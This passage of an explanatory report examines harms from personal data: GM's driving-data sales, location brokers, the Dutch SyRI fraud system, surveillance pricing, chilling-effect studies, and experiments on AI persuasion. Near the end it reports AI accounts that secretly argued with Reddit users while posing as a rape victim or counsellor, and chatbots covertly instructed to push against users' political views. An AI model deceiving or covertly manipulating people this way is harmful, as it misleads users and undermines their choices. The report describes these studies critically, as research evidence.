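GM stopped the sales after the New York Times exposed them in March 2024. The FTC's final order of January 2026 bars GM from giving driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. It also requires GM for 20 years, with a few exceptions, to get drivers' express consent before collecting such data. In May 2026, GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million without admitting liability. In October, it agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 36 attorneys general (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown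 Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*). A separate lawsuit by Texas was still open then.

Drivers have also sued GM and the brokers, and in April 2026 a federal judge allowed most of their claims to proceed. At this stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what happened. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), the judge observed that drivers have less control over the devices in their cars than over a computer or phone. The devices are hard to reach, and GM appears to control how they work, since it can switch OnStar on and off. The drivers also argued that losing control of their data was itself a loss under a federal anti-hacking law, but the judge found "overwhelming authority" against that reading.

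### Why Californians' premiums did not rise

GM also sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians, but insurers did not order reports on them. State law prohibits insurers from using driving data to set rates, and the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that no Californian paid a higher premium because of the sales. In Michigan, insurers may use data from third parties, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). California's rules on notice and opting out did not stop the sales, but the ban on using driving data to set rates worked better, probably because a violation would have affected the rates insurers charged, which regulators can inspect.

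Californians still had reason to complain, because GM sent LexisNexis the locations where drivers switched off the ignition, which could reveal visits to clinics, churches or other people's homes. LexisNexis did not use these locations to rate drivers, and Verisk's contract barred GM from sending them. LexisNexis could therefore have learned a great deal about people's lives from data it did not need. Republican political theorists would call this domination, even though no Californian's premium changed.

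Drivers in other states were harmed mainly by having worse options, because the same insurance cost more or was no longer available. One customer quoted by the FTC complained to GM about money and betrayal: "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." Someone who shares William Simon's view of credit histories could answer that people who brake hard probably have more accidents, and that careful drivers would otherwise pay for those accidents.

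This answer works better for the insurance plans that GM had joined in 2005. According to Nebraska, customers in those plans installed a device from the insurer and got a discount if they drove well. They knew what the insurer was measuring, so they could brake more gently, accept the cost or leave the plan. Smart Driver customers had none of these choices, because they did not know the data affected their insurance. The concealment therefore damaged their autonomy in a way that openly charging more for bad driving would not have. The damage was limited to one area of their lives, and GM could have avoided most of it by telling them the truth and letting them refuse.

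### Kochava and the sale of people's movements

The FTC alleged that Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, sold precise locations from hundreds of millions of mobile devices, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC bars Kochava from selling sensitive data without consent*. It also alleged that Kochava linked the locations to names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). Buyers could trace a phone to a reproductive health clinic, a church, an addiction recovery centre or a domestic violence shelter. Most of the phones' owners did not know that Kochava had the data, so they could hardly object.

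The GM cases include decisions that insurers made, while the FTC's case against Kochava concerned what buyers of its data could do, such as stalk someone or dismiss her from a job. In May 2023, the judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint because it alleged only that such harm was possible, not that it was likely. He allowed the FTC to amend the complaint, and in February 2024 he let the amended version proceed.

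The parties settled in May 2026, and Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The company may now sell sensitive location data only if the person consents and the data is used to provide a service she asked for. It must also offer people either a list of everyone who received their data or a way to have it deleted, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If Kochava chooses deletion, a woman who fears a particular buyer may never learn whether he has her data. The order expires after ten years, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules*.

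This case best fits domination among the five ways of harming autonomy, because strangers could buy the power to expose or find people who had no say in it. A sceptic would call it a risk of future wrongs. For a woman hiding in a shelter, the complaint is mainly about safety, but her autonomy depends on it because she cannot carry out her decision to leave a violent man if he can buy her address.

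Some organizations have acted on personal data they bought from other companies. In 2021, The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available app data to link a senior American priest's phone to a gay dating app, and he resigned. Government agencies also buy such data, which lets them avoid asking a judge for a warrant. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have argued that this does not apply to data anyone can buy. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies, including Customs and Border Protection, had used commercial location data without completing the required privacy assessments. He also described an allegation that an employee had used the data to track coworkers. If true, this is a small example of what republican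 political theorists fear, because only the employee's own restraint had protected the coworkers.

### A secret risk score for welfare fraud

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed the government to combine 17 categories of official records, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, debts and benefits. An intermediary body replaced the names with codes, matched the files and ran a risk model on them. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged and sent their data to a unit of the social affairs ministry, which decided whose names to pass on to the authorities as worth investigating.

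A flag alone did not stop anyone's benefits. But the government did not notify the people it flagged, although they could ask whether a register contained a report on them. It also refused to publish the model or the indicators it used, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. Someone who suspected a mistake therefore could not check how the model had produced its result.

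Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But it objected that SyRI was too opaque for anyone to check how it worked. Because the government had used the system in poor neighbourhoods, this opacity also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The state did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

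The SyRI judgment is firmer evidence than a settlement, because a court heard both sides. But the court ruled on the legislation and did not find that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person. The case is mostly about unchecked power and unequal treatment. A fraud inspector has power over benefit claimants in any welfare state, but they can usually ask why he has come and dispute his answer. SyRI weakened that check. It may also have inhibited people, since claimants who know that the state is looking for suspicious patterns, but not which ones, may avoid harmless things such as letting a friend stay for a month. The court did not have to establish whether anyone had done so.

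### Matching records to feed children

American schools use a similar technique to give children free meals. Children whose families receive food assistance, a federal benefit for households with low incomes, are entitled to these meals. Parents once had to apply, and some eligible children went without because a form was confusing or never came home. A 2004 law therefore required school districts to compare their enrolment lists with the state's food assistance records, a requirement that has applied to every district since 2008. If a child appears in both, the school signs her up for free meals without an application. The US Department of Agriculture has reported that, by the mid-2010s, states were signing up about nine in ten of these children automatically.

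The parents have no more control over the exchange than the Dutch claimants had, because two public bodies match their records without asking first. But the school tells them the result, and they can decline the meals. Mistakes are also much less serious, since an eligible child who isn't matched can still apply on paper, and a child who is matched by mistake receives free meals.

It is hard to find anyone whom this programme has made less able to run their own life, and families have more options because they have more money left for other things. This suggests that losing control over data does not always reduce autonomy. A strict control theorist could still say that the agencies should ask parents first. That would respect the few who object, but it would bring back some of the paperwork that kept children from eating.

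### Personalised prices

*Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), written for the EFF, defines surveillance pricing as using personal data to offer two people the same product at different prices. The EFF opposes the practice, which differs from a sale open to everyone and from an airline fare that rises for all customers as a plane fills up.

In January 2025, the FTC published early findings from a study of firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that help retailers set prices. The firms had at least 250 clients. Retailers could use the firms' tools to set prices or decide which products to show first, based on data such as a shopper's location, mouse movements and the goods left in an online basket. In one hypothetical example, a retailer shows a new parent more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the page. The FTC did not report how many shoppers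 had paid more because of their data.

For an investigation published in December 2025, Consumer Reports and its partners had more than 400 volunteers check the prices of the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, an American delivery service. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the gap for a single item reached 23%. Instacart said that it had varied the prices at random and had not used personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. The price differences alone do not show whether Instacart used shoppers' profiles. To find out, an investigator would have to vary the profiles deliberately or obtain the company's code.

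Personalised pricing does not make everyone worse off. Suppose ten people want a product that costs almost nothing to supply. Four of them would pay up to $100, and six would pay up to $50. A seller who has to charge everyone the same does best at $50, since

10 × $50 = $500, but 4 × $100 = $400

If personal data lets the seller tell the two groups roughly apart, it might charge $90 and $45 instead:

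(4 × $90) + (6 × $45) = $630

Six of the ten customers now save $5 each, but the other four pay $40 more each, so the ten together pay the seller $130 more.

The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised prices at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2023). They offered new customers randomly chosen prices and used the responses to train a model to predict what different kinds of business would pay. They then tested the model's prices on other customers. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers were worse off overall, although over 60% of them benefited.

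ZipRecruiter's old price had been well below the most profitable single price, so many of the customers who did better under personalized prices than under that single price would have preferred the old price to either. The customers were also businesses, and a business that will pay a lot for an advertisement is often just a larger one. A person may be willing to pay a lot because she is rich, or because she is ill and needs the product tonight. Charging her more might reduce inequality if she is rich, but it would exploit her if she is ill.

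For most purchases, the complaint about personalised pricing is about money and fairness. If Ines pays 40 cents more for antacids than her neighbour, she has a slightly worse option, but she can decide as well as before. Autonomy is more clearly at stake if the higher price means she can't afford something she needs, or if a shop uses her worries to decide what to show her. A shopper who suspects that showing interest raises the price may also hide what she wants, which is a minor form of inhibition.

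American legislators have responded to the use of personal data to set prices either by requiring shops to tell customers about it or by banning it. New York State requires retailers that set prices this way to display a notice. Skadden's *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (2026) quotes the wording: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A customer who reads the notice might decide to look elsewhere, but she does not learn which data the retailer used or whether her price is higher or lower than other people's.

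Maryland passed the first state ban in April 2026, and it took effect in October. It prohibits food retailers and grocery delivery services from using personal data to charge higher prices for certain foods, unless the customer consents or another exception applies, according to Inside Privacy's *Maryland enacts law on personalized food pricing* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 45 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, according to the National Law Review. Consumer advocates think the exemptions make the law unlikely to save anyone money. The consent exception could cause the same problem as at GM's dealerships if shops include consent in their loyalty card terms.

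New Jersey followed in July with a ban that covers data collected online and by cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also barred new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). In November, New York's city council approved a measure that covers goods and services generally, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

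A ban on using personal data to charge people different prices has to deal with discounts. A shop that may not charge one customer $5 and another $4 for the same item could set the price at $5 for everyone and send the second customer a $1 voucher. If the law allows personal vouchers, shops can largely continue to charge different people different prices. If it forbids them, customers who now get a lower price because of their data will lose it, and in Dubé and Misra's experiment such customers were the majority.

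## Studies of how people behave when they are watched

GM's drivers paid more because insurers acted on their data. A chilling effect can occur even if nobody acts on the data.

The hypothesis is that believing they are being recorded stops some people from doing lawful things they would otherwise do. Several findings would count against it. People told at random that they are under surveillance might behave like everyone else. Sensitive reading might begin to fall before the news that supposedly caused the drop, or harmless reading might fall just as much. People might also merely move the activity somewhere they think is safer, which would protect them without their giving anything up.

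Asking people is the easiest way to test whether being watched changes their behaviour, but it gives weaker evidence than records of what they did. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 30% of American adults had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. Changing a privacy setting counted as a step, but someone can do that and then carry on as before.

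### Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Facebook and other companies. Millions of people heard about the surveillance within days, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after the news.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched the terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew that the government was monitoring them. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint of 3.

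Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures. Since an average can't distinguish a sudden fall from a gradual one, Penney fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

views in month t = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·A + β₃·s + error

Here A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and s is the number of months since the disclosures. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the sudden change, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Penney left the article on Hamas out of his main results because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its views. Monthly views of the other 47 articles immediately dropped by about 694,000, or just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 each month before the disclosures, and fell by about 26,000 each month afterwards.

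Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, so only about 10 percentage points of the drop are specific to these articles. Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with others that should not worry anyone. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, while views of 34 articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by 2%. The comparison with articles on security agencies is less clear. In one version, views of these articles fell by about 19%. Penney calls that fall statistically insignificant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.01, and the fall becomes insignificant only after a correction for how each month's figure depends on the previous month's.

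Penney later presented his findings in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation had brought against the NSA, and the US Justice Department hired a statistician to challenge them. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that views peaked in April and were already falling in May, before newspapers had published anything from Snowden. He thinks the Boston Marathon bombing in April sent readers to articles about explosives, and that views would have fallen as that interest faded, with or without Snowden. Articles on bridges would have shown neither the rise nor the fall. Penney replied that a break in June fits the data better than a break in a neighbouring month. Salzberg answered that if views fluctuate a lot, a model that allows only one break can show a significant break in the wrong month.

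The counts also cover only desktop computers, as The Signpost noted in its otherwise admiring review, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017). By Salzberg's figures, the mobile share of Wikipedia views rose from 12% to 32% over the period. That shift alone would have cut an article's desktop views by 23%, from 88 to 68 out of every 100, even if interest in the article had stayed the same. The shift was too gradual to explain a sudden drop in June, but it could explain much of the decline that followed. When Salzberg added estimated mobile views to the earlier data, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their previous level.

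Each man was working for a party to the lawsuit. Salzberg's objections greatly weaken the claim that the chilling effect lasted. The immediate drop is better supported, but the evidence would be more convincing if Penney had separated the effect of the Boston bombings from that of Snowden's disclosures.

### Google searches

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, a list of embarrassing subjects and Google's most popular searches. Almost 6,000 people rated how likely a term was to get the searcher into trouble. The model gave every term, country and week its own baseline, so it measured only whether searches for risky terms changed more than searches for safe ones after 6 June.

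After the disclosures, searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to other terms on Google's index of search volume, on which the average score was 13. In the United States, they fell by more than three. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend held steady in the United States but fell slightly in the other countries. When Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012, they found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip is an unlikely explanation.

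The size of the fall in percentage terms is less certain. The 2015 paper puts it at roughly 10%, Penney cites 5%, and Salzberg points out that an analysis with more control variables in a later version seems to show a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. An early version prompted reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, a claim that StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration". Some people may have switched to a more private search engine, but not many. At the end of 2013, DuckDuckGo, the best known, had 0.4% of Google's traffic.

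Commercial tracking can have a similar effect. In March 2012, Google began to combine the data it held on each user across its services. Searches on subjects such as abortion, bankruptcy and HIV then fell by 3 to 7% relative to searches on neutral subjects, and searches about health fell most. The measured effect lasted only a month or two.

A fall of 5% could mean that one person in twenty stopped searching for these subjects altogether, which would be a serious loss for those few people. It could also mean that everybody skipped one search in twenty, which would hardly affect anyone's life. Wikipedia's page counts and Google's index don't show which happened.

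### A notice about the NSA

In an experiment, both groups live through the same news, which avoids the problem of the Boston bombings. In January 2015, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 Americans an invented Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State. She asked how likely they were to like it, share it, comment on it or write a post of their own. 121 participants, chosen at random, had read a notice, repeated three times, that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. Everyone also said what they thought of the air strikes and what they believed most Americans thought.

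The notice affected people's willingness to speak only in combination with their attitude to surveillance. It had no effect by itself, and it did not silence people with minority opinions in general. According to Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, those who supported or tolerated surveillance, who made up most of the sample, spoke out more when they thought the majority agreed with them and less when they thought it did not. One might have expected the opponents of surveillance to be the most intimidated.

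Stoycheff's evidence is weak. She divided 121 people by two further attitudes, which left few in each group. She asked about surveillance after showing the notice, so the notice may have influenced the answers. Participants also only predicted how they would respond to a hypothetical post.

### Confiding in a machine

Stoycheff's notice named a government agency, but someone typing a question to a chatbot may not think anyone is listening, and that can make them more open. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues published an experiment in which an animated interviewer on a screen asked personal questions. Participants who believed a computer ran the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person controlled it.

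In 2025, Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse reported twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an AI system would assess them, for example for a job, presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. This supports Roessler's view that people who know they are observed start to see themselves from the outside. But job applicants have always guessed what an assessor wants, and people who describe themselves differently have not necessarily changed.

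Neither experiment tested whether people hold back because a company will store what they write. An operator could test this by telling a random half of its users, before they type, that it stores conversations and that staff may read them, and then comparing how often the two halves ask about illness or debt. The test would cost little, but an operator that found a large difference would have little commercial reason to publish it.

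### Six months with cameras at home

Most of these studies measure a reaction to a single piece of news or notice. Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues looked at prolonged surveillance in a 2012 study. They installed cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households in Finland and logged the residents' use of computers, phones, televisions and loyalty cards for six months.

Nearly all of the twelve participants changed their behaviour, for example by avoiding being naked in front of the cameras or by taking private conversations elsewhere. Many reported annoyance or anxiety, but a standard questionnaire did not show serious damage to their mental health. Most had settled into new routines after about three months, though an unexpected visitor could upset them. One household left the study after six months because it could no longer bear the loss of privacy.

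The study had twelve participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show how common these effects would be. The participants had agreed to the cameras and knew who was running them. People who would have hated the arrangement presumably didn't volunteer, so the study may well understate how hard constant observation is to live with.

### Monitoring at work

Researchers have studied many employees, who seldom volunteer to be monitored. In 2022, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined the results of 70 samples. Electronic monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01, effectively zero, with performance. If an employer monitored half of its staff and half of all staff counted as stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55% of the monitored employees were stressed, compared with about 45% of the others.

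A larger meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers, also found that monitored workers were more stressed and performed no better. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively, but the increase in stress did not depend on how they were monitored.

In four experiments published in 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared surveillance by an algorithm with surveillance by a person and asked participants directly about their autonomy. In three of the experiments, participants monitored by the algorithm felt they had less autonomy, and in the two that asked people to come up with ideas, they did worse. Their sense of autonomy fell less when they believed the algorithm was meant to help them improve, not grade them. So the purpose of the monitoring seems to matter as well as the amount of data. However,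 participants reported only how autonomous they felt, and a worker can feel less free without making different decisions.

### Theft, crime and safety

Employers and governments often watch people to stop wrongdoing. A waiter stealing less because software checks his bills would not be called a chilling effect, since theft is unlawful. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed this kind of software. Identifiable theft fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the drop in theft could account for. Perhaps waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into selling.

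But monitoring can also increase the behavior it is meant to prevent. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees a set of tasks with an opportunity to cheat. The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the rest. The researchers suggest that people who are watched feel less responsible for their own conduct, as if that responsibility now belonged to the watcher. If this is right, monitoring can weaken the self-direction that autonomy requires, though software that catches a specific act of theft may still deter it.

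Eric Piza and colleagues found in a 2019 review that crime fell by about 13% in public places with security cameras, relative to similar places without them. The cameras worked best in car parks and had no clear effect on violence. Later studies have not always confirmed early results on observation. In Rialto, California, police officers used force about half as often on shifts when they wore cameras, but a later trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, found no detectable effect. In 2006, researchers reported that people put nearly three times as much money in an office honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it. Stephanie Northover and colleagues later combined the experiments on such pictures and found that the pictures did not make people more generous. Stoycheff's experiment is smaller than many of these, which is another reason to replicate it.

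Knowing that someone can catch wrongdoers may also make other people bolder. A survey by Danielle Citron and Penney found that a law against online harassment might encourage women in particular to take part online, which fits Simon's "warming effect". However, enforcing such a law requires only that the police can identify a harasser after a complaint, not that anyone record what everybody else reads.

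### Covert tracking, habit and good reasons

Marthews and Tucker state explicitly that they measured the effect of the publicity about surveillance, not of the surveillance itself. Google had been part of PRISM since January 2009, but the programme could hardly have changed anyone's searches before newspapers revealed it, because people do not hold back over surveillance they have never heard of.

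Covert tracking does not change people's behaviour, but it gives others power over them that they cannot resist. Telling people about the tracking lets them object, but also gives them a reason to hold back. A law that requires more prominent notices could therefore reduce domination but increase inhibition. The increase in inhibition might be modest, because a general notice is not very frightening. Marthews and Tucker observe in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) that a driver who reacts at once to a parked police car may ignore a programme that collects everyone's data. The car is a stronger sign that the authorities are interested in him.

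People who know about surveillance may stop reacting to it. Some may no longer mind, and others may have given up, as surveys about resignation suggest. Or they may already have rearranged their lives, as the Finnish households show. A study that starts now will find no effect on someone who stopped looking up her illness years ago. The lack of a visible reaction is therefore poor evidence that surveillance does no harm, although it is not evidence of harm either.

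Suppose a chilling effect is real and Ines is among those affected. She asks a pharmacist about her medicine instead of the chatbot, because the chatbot's operator keeps the conversations. Her options are slightly worse than before, since asking the chatbot, which is more convenient, now leaves a record. But her autonomy is intact, because she weighed the risk and acted for her own reason. It would be different if she had nobody else to ask, or if she had come to avoid such questions without thinking about it.

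The German court in the census case was worried about how people plan their lives, which is a larger matter than whether someone skips one question. Counts of searches and page views don't follow individuals, so researchers can't use them to tell whether those plans change. They would have to follow the same people for years and ask what they had wanted to do as well as what they did.

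## Experiments on whether personal data makes people easier to influence

People usually know when they have avoided a search because someone might be watching, but they may never find out that someone used their data to change their minds. Suppose Ines sees an advertisement for a stomach clinic and books an appointment. The advertisement may have persuaded her, and it may have done so more effectively than a general one because the clinic knew about her antacids. If the extra persuasion worked by bypassing her reasons instead of giving her better ones, it would be manipulation.

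Researchers can show that a message persuades by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't. To show that personal data helps, they have to compare a tailored message with the best one the same sender could have written without the data. If the general message moves readers by 8 points on a 100-point scale and the tailored one by 8.5, the data added only half a point to the tailored message's effect. To show manipulation, researchers also have to find out whether people would have accepted the influence if they had understood it.

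AI can almost certainly persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. It is much harder to show that personal data makes AI more persuasive, or that any added influence is manipulative.

### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan paid about 270,000 Facebook users to take a personality test through an app that also collected data about their friends. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that this might have affected up to 87 million people. The firm worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump before the 2016 US election, and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it had modelled the personality of every adult in the United States.

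Newspapers exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair in March 2018. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the firm had deceived Facebook users about what data an app collected. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used standard methods and widely available tools. She thought its claim to have more than 5,000 data points per person was probably exaggerated, and found that some of its own staff had doubted its predictions.

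These inquiries established that millions of people had lost control over their data. They could not determine whether the firm had changed any votes, because nobody had set aside a comparable group of voters who did not see its advertisements. In 2019, Vold and Whittlestone knew of no direct evidence that tailoring messages to personality could change political attitudes or votes.

### Advertisements matched to personality

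The evidence on shopping looked stronger. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues published three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. In the largest, they advertised a beauty retailer to women whose "likes" suggested they were extraverted or introverted. One advertisement showed a woman dancing in a crowd, and another a woman alone at a mirror. Women were about 50% more likely to buy something if the advertisement matched their presumed personality.

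The campaign reached about 3.1 million women, but only 390 bought anything. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, a ratio of 1.5 to 1 would mean 234 purchases in the matched group and 156 in the mismatched group, a difference of 78. Those extra sales could be worthwhile for a retailer, but the effect is far too small to amount to control over what people buy.

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned women to the advertisements. Facebook's software shows each advertisement to the users it predicts are likely to respond, so the two versions may have reached different kinds of women within the same target audience. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but random delivery would have ruled out this explanation.

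The comparison may also make the data look more useful than it is. A retailer that knows nothing about its customers would choose an advertisement that most people like, not one designed for the opposite personality.

### Political messages

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues studied political microtargeting, which means choosing messages for small groups of voters based on data about them. They tested many advertisements on one set of Americans, used machine learning to work out which advertisement suited which kind of person, and tested those matches on new participants. In the setting where targeting worked best, it was on average at least 70% more effective than the alternatives, which included showing everyone the single best message.

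Tappin and colleagues found an advantage from targeting mainly on one of the two policies they studied, which concerned immigration. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even randomly chosen messages changed opinions on the other policy, a universal basic income. Tappin and colleagues also found no evidence that using more than one fact about a person helped. A campaign that gains from targeting may therefore need very little data, and a law that stopped it from buying detailed profiles might not reduce its influence much.

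With language models, campaigns can write a new message for each voter instead of choosing from prewritten ones. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in 2024 with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote short messages on political issues, either with or without each reader's demographic and political details. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

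### Debates and conversations with language models

A debate gives a model more chances to use personal data. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. In the final version, published in 2025 with 900 participants, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher after debating GPT-4 with these details than after debating a human without them. If the chance were 30% against the human, it would be about 44% against GPT-4.

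The 81% figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, though many people cite it as the effect of the data alone. In the working paper, GPT-4 without the data also did better than humans, but not significantly. This suggests that the data helped but does not prove it, because finding one significant result and one insignificant result does not show that the two differ.

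The largest test is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave the models personal data in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and her explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
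- They trained models on earlier conversations together with such opinions and nine further facts, including age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model on the same data to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to persuade.

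These experiments relied on what participants told the researchers. A team at the University of Zurich instead used another model to infer people's attributes from their public Reddit posts. The team's AI accounts then argued with these people in a forum where users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Comments based on inferred attributes had the highest success rate, but the rate for general comments was nearly as high.

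The Reddit users had not agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study as important. They later abandoned it. A false identity can mislead readers even if the writer knows nothing about them, so the experiment is better evidence of deception than of the influence gained by using personal profiles.

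### Longer contact, real money and bodily signals

A nine-minute conversation may be too short for personal data to make a chatbot more influential. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and the third group's had neither. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept a larger number of impossible suggestions in a separate task.

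After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than other participants. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a stranger who seems to know too much. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalise probably caused the difference in that group. The rate at which people revealed personal information to this chatbot then grew faster than it did among people without personalisation. A chatbot's use of personal data may therefore encourage people to disclose more, even if it doesn't make the chatbot much more persuasive.

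Because people can accept advice and opinions without giving up money, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, asked about 1,300 Americans across two experiments to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Each charity's appeal was either general, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone quite different. In the first experiment, the clearer result was that tailoring an appeal to the wrong person reduced donations. In the second, tailoring it to the reader increased them. The first result is a reason for caution about studies such as Matz's, which compare a matched message with a mismatched one, because part of the difference may come from the mismatched message doing worse than a general one would.

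People have less control over their heart rate than over what they tell a chatbot. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. A chatbot argued against their opinions, sometimes with access to these measurements. Participants did not know about this access at first, and rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

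These are the largest gains from personal data in any of the recent experiments, but the evidence is weak. The sample was small, and the chatbot with measurements was also told to infer the participant's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions, so participants may have responded to a more assertive style, which a chatbot could adopt without measurements. Giving the chatbot the same instruction but somebody else's heart rate could separate the two explanations.

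### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Companies could try to influence their users for months. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search and other features of a commercial product, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. People who already used another assistant could give the chatbot a summary of their preferences. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some users' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

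Eight weeks of the hidden method changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation, in which the chatbot argued directly against the user's view, changed them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden method would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

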